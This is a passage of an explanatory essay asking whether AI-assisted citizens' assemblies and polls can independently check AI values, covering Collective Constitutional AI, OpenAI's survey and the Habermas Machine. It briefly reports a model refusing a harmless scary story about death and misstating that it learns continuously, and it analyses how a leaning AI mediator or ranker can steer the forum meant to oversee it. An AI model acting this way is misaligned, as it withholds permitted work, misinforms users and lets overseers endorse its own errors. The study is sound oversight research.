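# Can AI-assisted public deliberation serve as an independent check on AI values?

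## What is a deliberative check on an AI's values, and where does AI enter it?

A deliberative check on an AI's values is a process in which ordinary people learn how an AI system behaves, discuss how it should behave, and deliver a judgement that its developer or a regulator can act on. Researchers, companies and civic organisations have proposed using citizens' assemblies, deliberative polls and online consensus tools for this purpose. Such forums have also begun to use language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, for clerical and editorial work, so participants may be judging an AI partly through material that an AI has prepared.

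An imaginary assembly of 100 people, drawn by lot, has four weekends to decide what an AI assistant should refuse to do. By the third weekend the organisers have several hundred pages of transcript and too few staff to read them, so they ask a language model to draft a report from them. The draft reads well. It reports that members were divided, but leaned towards caution, on whether an assistant should discuss assisted dying with a terminally ill adult. A few members remember the discussion differently, but members sat at different tables and nobody heard all of it, and the assembly approves the draft. If the model's training had already inclined it to caution on that subject, the assembly may just have endorsed the model's view as its own.

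Members of the public have already been asked questions of this kind. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* asked 503 people in India and the United States how AI agents should be used. The Collective Intelligence Project, a partner in the forum, explained in *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* that it wanted to know what leeway and limits such agents should have.

### How a model comes by its values

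A developer first trains a model to predict the next word in an enormous body of human writing. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) was trained on about 500 billion words, which *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) equates to about 56,000 years of human reading. A model picks up many attitudes from this text, but no settled policy on what to refuse. Much of that policy comes from a later step, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's answers and further training makes it more likely to give the kind they preferred. Developers also add guardrails that block particular content.

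Some developers also use a value document, a written statement of how the model should behave, which they may call a "constitution" or "model specification". In one common method, a model grades answers against the document, and training favours the answers that score well. Errors can enter at any of these points. The raters may be unlike the public, the document may contain a bad rule, or training may produce a habit that nobody wrote down. An assembly can check the document most easily, since its members can read a paragraph and say that it is wrong. To find an unwritten habit, they would have to look at the model's behaviour.

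AI may also have influenced the members' views long before they are invited. Many people now ask chatbots to explain the news or to word a difficult letter, and a model that consistently frames a subject one way could shift their opinions. Sharoff describes a general mechanism in which people learn the language and assumptions of their culture from the texts they read, and models tend to amplify patterns that are frequent in their training data. The strength of this effect is uncertain, partly because chatbots tend to flatter users by repeating their own opinions back to them. But if everyday use does shift opinion, banning computers from the assembly will not undo it.

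### The forums

A mini-public is a group of ordinary people, usually chosen by lot to mirror a population, who learn about an issue, discuss it and report their conclusions. Organisers use the names for these groups loosely. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), which proposes mini-publics for decisions about personal data, lists citizens' panels and sortitions among the variants and notes that mini-publics typically reach high rates of agreement. They are no longer rare. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026) reports that the organisation has collected more than 800 representative deliberative processes since 1971.

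A citizens' assembly is a mini-public that meets over several sessions and ends with jointly written recommendations. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* describes members spending significant time learning and then looking for common ground through facilitated discussion. Someone therefore has to draft recommendations that all the members can endorse.

A deliberative poll gives its members the same questionnaire before and after discussion and measures how their answers change. James Fishkin's *Making Deliberative Democracy Practical* (2011) describes the usual form. A random sample meets for a weekend, reads balanced briefing materials, talks in small groups with trained moderators, and puts questions to competing experts. The moderators do not seek consensus and the questionnaires are confidential, which lowers the risk that group pressure produces a false consensus. Answers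 to more than two-thirds of the opinion questions change significantly. In October 2025 Fishkin's Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a poll of this type on Colorado's AI law, with 202 participants from across the United States, 52 from Colorado, and control groups, according to the lab's report, *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*.

Online consensus tools such as Polis, an open-source platform, don't require participants to meet. Participants submit short statements and vote on one another's, and software groups people with similar voting patterns so that organisers can see what divides the groups and what they share. One chapter of the OECD report, *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*, describes a 2024 Finnish consultation with over 18,000 participants. Austria's 2022 climate assembly used Polis to put its draft recommendations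 to about 6,000 people outside the assembly. The software groups voters using an older form of machine learning that needs no language model, though organisers can add one to summarise the statements.

### Why organisers turn to AI

Fishkin's trilemma is the standard explanation. It holds that achieving any two of political equality, mass participation and deliberation tends to crowd out the third. Political equality, in his definition, means the process counts each person's views equally. Mass participation means large numbers of ordinary citizens acting to influence policy. Deliberation means weighing reasons together, with decent information and a balanced discussion. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, give an example of each pair. A mass vote is equal and inclusive, but the voters need not deliberate. An open online forum lets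 anyone argue, but organised interests take it over. A deliberative poll gives a few hundred people an equal voice and a proper discussion, but leaves out everybody else.

The obstacle is largely labour. The OECD chapter cites advice to split deliberating citizens into groups of six to eight, so a discussion among 10,000 people needs at least 1,250 groups, each with a facilitator. When a British government consultation draws 30,000 responses, reading them takes 25 analysts three months on average. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) bases its case on this obstacle, arguing that automated synthesis and moderation cost little for each added participant.

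That is a good argument about the organisers' time, but it is much weaker for participants, who, as *Habermolt* (2026) points out, must still read, write and come back as the discussion moves on. *Habermolt* therefore proposes AI representatives that deliberate in people's place. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to hesitate, arguing that assemblies build civic capacities that people keep only through practice.

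### The stages at which a model can act

At each stage where a model takes over some of the imaginary assembly's work, there is something a member can no longer see for herself.

Members need to be briefed before they deliberate. In a deliberative poll, an advisory committee representing competing interests vets the briefing materials. An AI model can write or simplify these materials, or answer members' questions about them in a chat window. In an EU-funded project that Sharoff describes, between 92 and 96 per cent of the sentences tested from European Parliament and United Nations documents needed simplifying. One example from the project changes a Scottish life expectancy of "76.8 years for males" to 77 years for boys. That change loses nothing important, but members who get only the simplified version cannot tell what a simplification dropped or which arguments never reached the briefing.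 They also don't know what answers other members received in the chat window.

Next, the organisers ask the participant for her opinion. A paper form asks everyone the same questions, but a conversational system chooses each new question based on her last answer. She doesn't see the questions it left out, or whether someone with opposing views got gentler ones. Polis gives organisers a cruder way to shape what participants are asked, since they usually start the voting with "seed" statements of their own.

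AI may change a member's words before anyone else reads them. Machine translation let people contribute to the EU's Conference on the Future of Europe in all 24 official languages. Sharoff hopes that models will also turn personal stories into structured arguments, because formal forums tend to discount stories. The member can check a rewrite of her own contribution if the organisers show it to her in a language she reads. She sees only the rewritten version of everyone else's contributions, so she cannot tell how much of the wording or conviction was the writer's.

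An AI facilitator is a language model that takes part in a live conversation to guide it without deciding its outcome. It may ask for reasons or encourage quiet members to speak. Simpler software has done part of this job for years. In 2021 the Chilean Senate helped to organise a three-day online deliberation among 514 people, in which an automated moderator called Alice shared out speaking time. Our member sees only the prompts at her own table. This matters more with an AI facilitator than with human ones, because a human who keeps cutting off the same side harms the discussion at one table, while a model that does so affects every table at once.

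Summaries come next, and they feed back into the discussion. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) explains that facilitators have to synthesise views continuously while an assembly is sitting and again for its report. A member can notice when a summary omits her own point, but she can hardly notice when it omits one made at a table where she never sat. Professional analysts have the same trouble. When the British government tested its tool Consult on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, the software was good at finding themes but struggled to identify the ones it had missed. Having another model check the summaries is a weak remedy for now, because the same paper found that off-the-shelf models' ratings of such summaries correlate only loosely with people's.

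Drafting turns the summary into a position. An AI mediator is a language model that takes participants' separate opinions and writes a group statement, a text meant to express their common ground, which it offers as their shared position. Participants do not see the candidate statements it leaves out. Google DeepMind's mediator, the Habermas Machine, may generate 32 candidates and return only one or a few.

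That system chooses among the candidate statements by predicting how each member would rank them and holding a simulated election. The member does not see the vote cast for her. She could ask for a record of it, but she would then be checking a prediction of her opinion on statements she has never read. An AI representative like those in *Habermolt* also predicts what she would argue.

A deliberative poll has fewer of these stages than an assembly. Members fill in their own questionnaires instead of writing a joint draft. The poll still includes briefing and moderation, which may matter a good deal in a format where most opinions change.

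### What organisers use today

The OECD report, which the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung co-financed, is the broadest recent survey. OECD staff collected 50 cases from 22 countries and sorted them into nine types of use: information development, sense-making, translation, transcription, virtual assistance, moderation, facilitation, simulation, and participation architecture (whole platforms such as Polis). The foundation's brief, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), gives the counts. Sense-making, the analysis and summary of large amounts of text, is the most common, with 15 cases, followed by virtual assistance with nine and translation with eight. The other six types have at most four cases each.

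The OECD warns that the cases come from desk research and do not generalise. They include ordinary consultations and city chatbots, so they are a poor guide to mini-publics in particular. The counts also add up to 50, one label per case, although the chapter says that many tools do several jobs. For example, a youth homelessness assembly in Deschutes County, Oregon, used a single platform for transcription, sense-making and information development. With those reservations, the pattern fits organisers' incentives, since they automate the reading first because they lack the resources to do it themselves. The OECD describes most adoption as still ad hoc or in pilots. Members have very little chance of catching an omission at the summarising stage.

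### Independence

Whether any of this damages the check depends on whether the check is independent, meaning that an error in the AI's values does not also cause the check to approve that error. Two thermometers calibrated against the same faulty reference will agree with each other, but their agreement is not evidence that either reading is correct.

Independence comes in degrees, and one can write the degree down. Let *r* be a mistaken rule, say that an assistant should never discuss assisted dying. Some models have a leaning towards *r*, a consistent tendency to favour that side of the question, and others do not. Hold the forum fixed, change only the leaning of the model that assists it, and compare:

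*D* = P(forum approves *r*, given a model that leans towards *r*) − P(forum approves *r*, given a model that does not)

If 20 in 100 such assemblies would approve the rule with a neutral model and 50 in 100 would with a leaning one (the figures are invented), *D* is 0.3. A *D* of zero means the leaning makes no difference to the verdict, and a *D* of one means the forum only repeats the model's leaning. *D* can differ between questions and between stages of the process.

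*D* measures steering, which is a change in participants' conclusions caused by the AI rather than by their information, their reasons or one another. The before-and-after figures from a single forum can't isolate steering, because deliberation is supposed to change minds and usually does. *D* also misses the influence of everyday chatbot use, which raises or lowers both probabilities together. A human-only arm, a comparison group that deliberates on the same question without any language model, doesn't reveal this influence either if its members regularly use chatbots.

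Accuracy is one of three virtues that people easily mistake for independence. If a slanted briefing has changed members' minds, the check has failed even if a summary accurately reports what they now think. A note-taker who loses a fifth of the comments at random is inaccurate, but his errors have nothing to do with the AI's values.

Tessler and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, want to build fairness among participants into an AI mediator through the rule that combines participants' predicted rankings. Such a rule can weigh everyone equally, but it can only choose among the candidate statements it receives. If one model wrote them all with the same slant, the winning statement will have that slant even when every participant's ranking counts equally.

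Legitimacy, a body's right to have its decision respected, is a separate property. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) argues that choices about research priorities get their authority from human deliberation, however accurately an AI could predict the result. If that is right, even a perfect forecast of an assembly's verdict could not replace the assembly. But an assembly with a fair lottery and a public mandate may still not be independent of the model that drafted its report.

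An assembly that has legitimacy but not independence may be worse than no assembly. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), an article about government agencies, uses the term "values laundering" for AI systems that settle trade-offs without human participation and hide the value choices behind apparent neutrality. An assembly without independence would hide those choices better, because they would appear to be the public's own. The article also suggests that oversight becomes less necessary once a system is truly aligned with the public good. That may be true, but someone has to establish that the system is aligned, and an assembly that adopts the system's errors cannot do so.

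## Have public deliberations changed what AI models are told to value?

Before an assembly's verdict can affect an AI, someone has to turn the members' opinions into principles, the developer has to accept those principles into its value document, and training has to make the model follow them. The public's input can get lost at any of these steps, even if the members judged well and no model slanted their judgement. Several developers have asked the public how their models should behave since 2023, and two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, have published enough detail to trace the input through most of these steps.

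Public deliberations have had a small effect so far. Anthropic trained an experimental model on principles that members of the public had proposed and voted for. After a large survey, OpenAI announced new wording for part of its value document but turned down two requests that would have changed its policy.

### A constitution built from public votes

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran its experiment in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP). Earlier that year, CIP had set up a series of "alignment assemblies" to find out how the public could shape AI. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes each step of the experiment. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and geography, but its tools could not match them by race. The organisers screened out people who had no familiarity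 with generative AI.

Participants used a modified version of Polis to vote on short statements about how a chatbot should behave. After 30 votes, they could add statements of their own. The organisers provided 21 initial examples, seven of which drew on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants did not discuss anything with one another, so this was a vote rather than a deliberation. Huang and colleagues suggest that discussion could produce a more reflective public voice.

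The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators cut the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything they considered irrelevant. For example, they removed a rule that the AI should report illegal activity because the model had no means of reporting anything. That's a sensible technical reason, but the organisers applied it without giving the voters a say.

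The organisers then ranked the remaining statements by a score called group-aware consensus (GAC). Polis had sorted the voters into two groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. The score multiplies the estimated share of each group that agrees with a statement:

GAC(*s*) = P(agree with *s*, given group A) × P(agree with *s*, given group B)

The organisers set the cut-off score at 0.723 to get 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. A statement's score was its share of support in one group multiplied by its share in the other, so strong support in the larger group couldn't make up for rejection in the smaller one. A statement supported by 85 per cent of each group would have scored 0.7225 and just missed the cut-off.

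A bare majority could not have put anything into this constitution, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is too harsh in describing the process as a kind of majority rule. Its objection is that the chosen principles govern the model even when the person using it rejects them, which is true.

Another drawback of the high bar is that the constitution leaves out whatever divided the voters. One proposed statement was that the AI should put the common good before individual preferences or rights, and another was that it should put personal responsibility and liberty before collective welfare. Neither won enough support across the two groups to be included. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that they left trade-offs between conflicting principles to the model. On questions like this one, where people disagree, the public's constitution contains no instruction, so the model's existing leaning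 may determine its answer.

Two people split the statements into separate ideas, three merged the repetitions, and the team reworded each result as an instruction beginning "Choose the response that". They used no language model to turn the voters' views into the final text, so the link between the two is unusually direct.

The finished public constitution had 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's, and about half of the concepts overlapped. The public's text placed more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people, and it described good behaviour more often than it prohibited bad behaviour. Some of Anthropic's principles, such as one against giving an impression of medical authority, had no close match in the public's text.

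### What the public's text did to the model

To test whether the text mattered, the team trained two models identically except for the constitution. The model trained with the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a test that measures whether models rely on stereotypes when a question gives too little information to answer. The two models performed almost identically in mathematics (85.6 and 85.2 per cent) and language understanding (72.3 and 72.4 per cent).

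On a test of political opinions, neither model was further left or right than the other. The public's model scored two to three percentage points lower on similarity to every political group, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often.

Human raters also compared the models' answers and found no significant difference in helpfulness. The model based on Anthropic's constitution scored 22 Elo points higher on harmlessness, which corresponds to winning about 53 per cent of comparisons. This small difference is hard to interpret because the paper's table labels the same score "harmfulness", which would reverse the result.

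The public's principles changed the model's behaviour, but not always in ways the voters would likely have wanted. One principle favoured the response that was "least scary", and the model trained on the public's principles refused to tell a scary story about death. Another principle favoured responses that showed learning from mistakes. When asked whether it could learn new things, the same model replied that it was designed to learn continuously, while the model trained on Anthropic's principles replied that its knowledge did not change with new experiences.

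The voters had seen only abstract rules. Huang and colleagues suggest showing future participants examples of model behaviour, and these two answers are a good reason to do so, because an assembly member may approve a rule and still object to how a model trained on it behaves.

The experiment led Anthropic to add one principle, on respect for disability rights, to its own constitution, according to the company's model card for Claude 3 (2024). In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long explanatory constitution, which its own staff wrote.

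### Rankings in place of discussion

OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme, launched in 2023, gave grants to 10 teams across 12 countries, according to *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026). *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey that covers these experiments briefly, reports that public opinion shifted often, participant selection was biased, and opinions on polarising issues were hard to combine. OpenAI then formed a Collective Alignment team. OODA Loop reported at the time that the team would build a system for collecting public input and "encoding" it into the company's products.

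The team's main study, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025), surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries to compare their preferences with the Model Spec, the document that sets out values for OpenAI's models. Roughly a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all of them had to be able to read English.

Each participant read five to 20 invented requests to a chatbot, ranked four answers that a language model had generated for each one, and explained the ranking. Participants also rated ready-made criteria for a good answer and could write their own. They worked alone and did not read the Model Spec.

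OpenAI also had GPT-5 Thinking, one of its own models, rank those answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80 per cent of the time.

The 80 per cent figure depends on the ranker as well as on the Spec. OpenAI notes that the ranker's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. A model that has already learned what people like could often agree with them even if the Spec had little effect on its rankings. OpenAI leaves testing other models to future research. Because OpenAI's own model measured how far the public agreed with OpenAI, the measurement was not independent, even if the figure is accurate.

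Models also helped turn the disagreements into proposals. In one method, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, suggested edits to the Spec, and kept those that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. An edit could therefore be kept because of how this particular ranker interpreted it. In the other method, a researcher reviewed the responses and proposed changes, and a model judged whether the participants' written reasons supported each one.

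The researcher caught things that the automated method missed. In one conversation, for example, the researcher inferred that participants would want the chatbot to respond to an indirect sign of suicidal intent. But OpenAI points out that researchers can't read everything as the number of participants grows, which is also why assembly organisers use AI. With either method, OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals were what they had meant.

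In January 2026 the team released more material from this survey in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of participants' criteria for 986 requests. Language models had first filtered out unclear and irrelevant entries. The fuller version has about 15 criteria for each request, including ones that conflict. The short version has at most four, all highly rated and compatible with one another, which a language model helped merge and rewrite.

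The short list of criteria is easier to use but loses some of the disagreement. For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny (the marriage of one man to several wives) in rural Senegal, the full list includes one criterion against adding moral or religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another in favour of including relevant Islamic context. The short list includes neither. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short list often reflects the dominant perspectives among the participants.

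They also tested whether the criteria predicted preferences about new answers, with 982 people and 140 of the requests. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The scores agreed with the combined ranking of everyone who judged a request in about three-quarters of comparisons. The criteria therefore predicted this group's average preferences fairly well but individual members' preferences poorly.

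The release did not commit OpenAI to anything. Hitzig and colleagues state that the criteria represent the people surveyed and not the company.

### Where the public and the developer disagreed

Agreement was the most common result in OpenAI's survey, and was especially high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. In Anthropic's experiment, half of the concepts overlapped, including privacy and the good of humanity. This is some reassurance that the developers had not written anything bizarre. But few people oppose honesty or privacy, so the agreement shows little about what happens when the public wants something the developer does not.

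The gaps in OpenAI's survey mostly concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a short news summary, reports the outcomes for the first two. OpenAI adopted wording that allows political content on any topic if it is "crafted for an unspecified or broad audience".

OpenAI classed a proposal as a "change of principle" if participants wanted something the Spec's principles did not support, and as a "clarification" if the principles already supported what they wanted but the wording was ambiguous. LLMBase describes the political wording as a clarification. If that is right, the public helped OpenAI express its existing policy more clearly and did not overrule it. Anthropic's disability principle is a slightly better example of public influence because the public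 supplied something the company's text had lacked, though nothing suggests that Anthropic had held the opposite view.

According to LLMBase, participants gave substantial support to allowing political content tailored more closely to particular audiences, and they also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI rejected the first policy change because of the risk of large-scale, individually targeted political persuasion. It postponed the second pending more research and product work.

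OpenAI may have been right about both. Participants judged one answer at a time, and a persuasive message that looks harmless on its own can be dangerous when a campaign sends a different version to each of ten million voters. The company also notes that participants assessed erotica without having to consider children's safety or emotional reliance on a chatbot. A developer that adopted every popular preference from a survey like this would be reckless.

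But these are reasons to let the participants deliberate. In a citizens' assembly or deliberative poll, they would have heard the argument about mass persuasion and questioned experts on it before deciding. If they had still wanted tailored political content, OpenAI would have had to explain why its judgement should override their informed one. Because OpenAI asked for quick individual rankings instead, it could set the result aside by arguing that participants had not considered the wider consequences.

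### Who was free to ignore the result

OpenAI's internal reviewers weighed the preferences people expressed in its public survey against safety policy, product plans already under way, and risks that the survey could not show. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at the company can propose a change to the Model Spec, and that staff from a broad set of departments approve the final text. Nobody outside the company has a vote, though OpenAI says that public feedback of various kinds has led to many changes.

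The structure of the Model Spec further limits the public's influence. Some of its rules are fixed, such as the safety boundaries on helping someone make a bomb. Others are defaults, such as tone, which a user can change by asking. OpenAI warned in its 2025 study that the higher a rule's authority, the less likely the company was to adopt a public proposal about it. The public therefore has more influence over defaults that users can already change than over rules that nobody outside the company can switch off.

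There is a good argument for limiting the public's influence over some rules. A thousand people ranking chatbot answers should not be able to vote away a rule against helping with weapons. But the rules that the public is least able to change are also the ones where a mistaken value would do the most damage.

Adopting a change to the Model Spec may not change how a model behaves. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not fully follow the document. Training can lag behind the text, teach something inconsistent with it, or fail to cover an unusual situation. OpenAI has published test scenarios to measure the gap, so outsiders can at least check a model against the document once a change is adopted.

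*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) distinguishes aligning an AI with people's preferences from giving people collective control over it. Control depends on who takes part at which stage, which decisions are open to them, and how their input affects the outcome. The developers decided nearly all of this themselves. For Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and its partner chose the population, moderated the statements and set the cut-off. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), the company invited participants to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" The rules they picked were for a research model.

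The experiment measured bias, ability, political opinions and raters' preferences, but not legitimacy. A model can do well on all four measures even if the people who wrote its constitution have no right to be obeyed. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* therefore overstates the result when it claims the experiment showed that public constitutions can match or exceed developers' own in legitimacy. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* concludes, more accurately, that the major developers have explored democratic methods but do not seem to have meaningfully adopted them.

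Meta's programme has the opposite weakness to Anthropic's. Its Community Forums, which it runs with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, are deliberative polls, so participants do learn about the issues and discuss them. Rose, who worked at Meta during the partnership, reports in *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026) that the partnership has since grown into a consortium of several companies. The 2025 forum on AI agents is part of this effort.

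The company receives the results as percentages. If support for letting an agent spend money without asking fell from 60 to 45 per cent (invented figures), someone at the company would still have to decide whether to prohibit it, add a warning, or give users a setting they can change. Anthropic's voters never discussed the sentences they produced, but those sentences went straight into training. Meta's participants do hold discussions, but other people do all the drafting.

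Rose is enthusiastic about these forums, though he helped build them and so has a stake in their reputation. But he writes that many of the early projects seemed merely "nice to have", which made it easy to keep them out of core governance. He suggests a "People's Constitutional AI Council" that could move from public input towards public oversight. The council would need powers that a survey panel lacks, including at least the right to a public answer when the developer refuses a recommendation.

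CIP also runs Global Dialogues, a recurring survey of people in many countries about AI. It can show developers where opinion differs between countries, but the results can affect a value document only if a developer chooses to use them.

### Assemblies outside the companies

Organisers outside the AI companies can choose their own questions, participants and software, which reduces the developers' control over the process. Rose lists several American examples, including the Snohomish Civic Assembly on AI, the Utah Common Ground Panels on AI and Engaged California. These efforts aim to influence public policy, so their recommendations would affect a model mainly through law or public pressure.

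The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to put community assemblies and global citizen deliberation at the centre of international AI governance. Its supporters include the Global Citizens' Assembly, the Ada Lovelace Institute, universities and civic groups from several continents. Connected by Data, a British organisation, is its interim secretariat. In July 2026 the campaign published a white paper and then recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations forum. In September it held workshops to design a toolkit for communities that want to run their own assemblies.

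The campaign has no authority over any developer. It can make recommendations to the United Nations forum, but the forum can adopt or ignore them, and companies would have no duty to comply unless governments acted. An assembly run with the campaign's toolkit could be far more independent of Anthropic or OpenAI than the companies' own projects have been. But to change what a model is told to value, the assembly would need either a developer that had agreed in advance to respond or a legislature willing to turn its recommendations into law.

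## How does an AI mediator write a group's consensus, and does it work?

An assembly's members have to put their conclusions into words, and an AI mediator can do that for them. The best-studied one is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built and tested with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree.

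*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* reports that participants preferred the AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators by a modest margin, and that groups were less divided after using it. This is decent evidence that the AI can write text people will accept, but much weaker evidence that the group would have reached the same position without it, which is what matters for a check on AI values.

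### From private opinions to a group statement

About five people receive a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each has five minutes to write a paragraph giving their opinion, usually with reasons. The members never talk to one another. The AI works like a "caucus mediator", who meets each party privately and then proposes something they might all accept.

A generative model reads all the paragraphs and drafts 16 candidate group statements. A second language model, the personalised reward model, then reads one member's paragraph next to one candidate and produces a score *r* for how much that member is likely to agree with it. DeepMind trained this model on rankings by real participants, using a standard formula called the Bradley–Terry model:

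P(member *i* prefers *s* to *t*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*ᵢ(*s*) − *r*ᵢ(*t*)))

If two statements have equal scores, the model predicts a 50 per cent chance that the member will prefer the first. If one scores a point higher, the chance that the member will prefer it rises to about 73 per cent.

Sorting each member's 16 scores from highest to lowest gives a predicted ballot. The machine counts these ballots with the Schulze method, which compares the candidates two at a time. A candidate that beats every rival wins. Sometimes no candidate does, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The method then compares chains of victories, judging each chain by its narrowest victory. Near-identical candidates can't split the vote under this rule, which is useful when one model has written all the candidates.

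The machine repeats this process to give members several winning statements to choose from. There are normally four, according to *habermas machine*, a LessWrong explainer that draws on the study's supplementary materials. Members rank these statements themselves, and the Schulze method picks the group's favourite. Each member then writes a private critique of it. The generative model uses the critiques to draft revised statements, which members also rank. Each member then chooses between the first winner and the revised one. The round takes about 15 minutes.

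Members cast real votes, but only on statements that have already won an election in which they took no part. For example, four runs with 16 candidates each would produce 64 drafts, and members would see only four of them. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the machine infers people's preferences, whereas some other tools ask for them.

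### Why the machine counts rankings

An earlier version had no election. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, fed the predicted scores into a formula from welfare economics and chose the statement with the highest result:

*W* = [(1/*n*) Σ *u*ᵢ^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

Here *u*ᵢ is member *i*'s predicted agreement, *n* is the number of members, and α sets how heavily the formula penalises inequality between them. When α is zero, *W* is the average. As α grows, *W* approaches the score of the least satisfied member. Suppose one statement would get scores of 6, 6, 6, 6 and 1 from a group of five, and another would get five 4s. The first statement has the higher average (5 against 4), but the second ranks higher when α is very high, because its lowest score is 4 and not 1.

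The choice of α made no reliable difference when Bakker and colleagues tested it, even though it looks like an important decision about fairness. Neither the average rating nor the lowest rating changed much, probably because statements chosen for their high average rating had already won over many of the dissenters.

Adding up scores also assumes that one person's 6 means the same as another's, and it rewards people who exaggerate, as Tessler and colleagues discuss in their 2026 paper on AI mediation. Rankings avoid both problems, but they don't record how strongly members feel. A member who finds a statement intolerable may submit the same ballot as one who finds it slightly worse than the alternative.

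### What the model leaves out of the election

An example shows how much depends on which statements reach the ballot. Let the imaginary assembly's question be how an AI assistant should respond when a terminally ill adult asks about assisted dying. Statement A says the assistant should refuse to discuss it. Statement B says it should answer questions but never raise the subject itself. Statement C says it should discuss assisted dying as freely as any other medical topic. A table of five members ranks them like this:

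| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | A | B | C |
| Two | C | B | A |
| One | B | A | C |

B beats A by three votes to two, because both of C's supporters prefer B to A. B also beats C by three to two, because both of A's supporters prefer B to C. B wins, even though only one member ranks it first.

Now suppose the generative model never drafts B. A beats C by three votes to two, so the group's statement is that the assistant should refuse. No member has changed her mind and the count is correct, so the choice of candidates alone has changed the result. In the Habermas Machine, the generative model makes that choice.

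A leaning in the model could affect the verdict in this way. If a neutral model drafted B for 90 tables in 100, and a model that leans towards caution drafted it for only 50, the cautious model would produce a refusal at 50 tables instead of 10. In this invented example, the measure of steering, *D*, would be 0.4, even though the voting rule was fair.

A wrong prediction can have the same effect. If the reward model predicts that the fifth member will rank the statements A, B, C, as an ordinary supporter of A would, then A beats both B and C by three to two. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that such models may be less accurate for people who do not write in standard English. The members' own vote can correct the mistake only if B still reaches them in one of the other runs.

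The critique round gives members another chance. One of C's supporters could write that the assistant should at least answer questions, and the mediator would then probably draft B. But she would have to think of the compromise herself, which is the job she was relying on the mediator to do.

The original system did little to prevent a narrow set of candidate statements. Tessler and colleagues explain that it only stopped the generative model from proposing the exact same statement twice. They now recommend that the drafts reflect the range of opinion in the group, but say researchers still need better ways to measure this.

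The generative model can also add ideas of its own. *habermas machine* describes a session in which a group discussed whether voting should be compulsory. The winning statement mainly opposed compulsion and proposed that the government invest in other ways of raising turnout, which no participant had suggested. That could be good mediation, since people often get past a disagreement because someone thinks of a new option.

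In a less encouraging example from the 2022 system, three people had written about whether to lower speed limits. One wanted lower limits in some built-up areas and better enforcement, another wanted lower limits generally, and the third thought the limits were mostly fine. The system wrote that current limits were appropriate and called for stricter enforcement and more education about the effects of driving fast. Two of the three had asked for at least some lower limits, and nobody had mentioned education. Bakker and colleagues picked this example at random from the divisive questions. One example can't show how often such mismatches occur, but a reader who saw only the final statement wouldn't know about this one.

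Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, make the general criticism that a vote held after the drafting hands a new form of agenda control to the language model. Their alternative applies fairness to every word as the machine writes it. A language model represents each member, based on that member's opinion, and gives a probability π to each possible next word. The score of a complete statement *X* is that of the member whom it suits least:

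score(*X*) = minᵢ Σₜ β log πᵢ(word *t*, given the words before it)

The constant β only sets the scale. The program searches for the statement with the highest score, and Blair and Larson report that it serves the worst-off member better than the Habermas Machine does. However, the "members" are language models standing in for people. A separate reference model also proposes the words that the search may consider, so a model still has some control over the agenda, though less than when it proposed whole statements.

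Blair and Larson also describe a method that draws the statement by lot. It sets the odds so that no subgroup could do better by taking its fair share of the probability, which is 40 per cent for two members out of five, and assigning it to statements it prefers. The two supporters of C would then have a real claim on the outcome, whereas majority voting gives them nothing beyond B. Blair and Larson demonstrated the guarantee on a toy problem with only 81 possible texts. An assembly might have trouble explaining to the public that it chose its recommendation by lot.

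### The contest with human mediators

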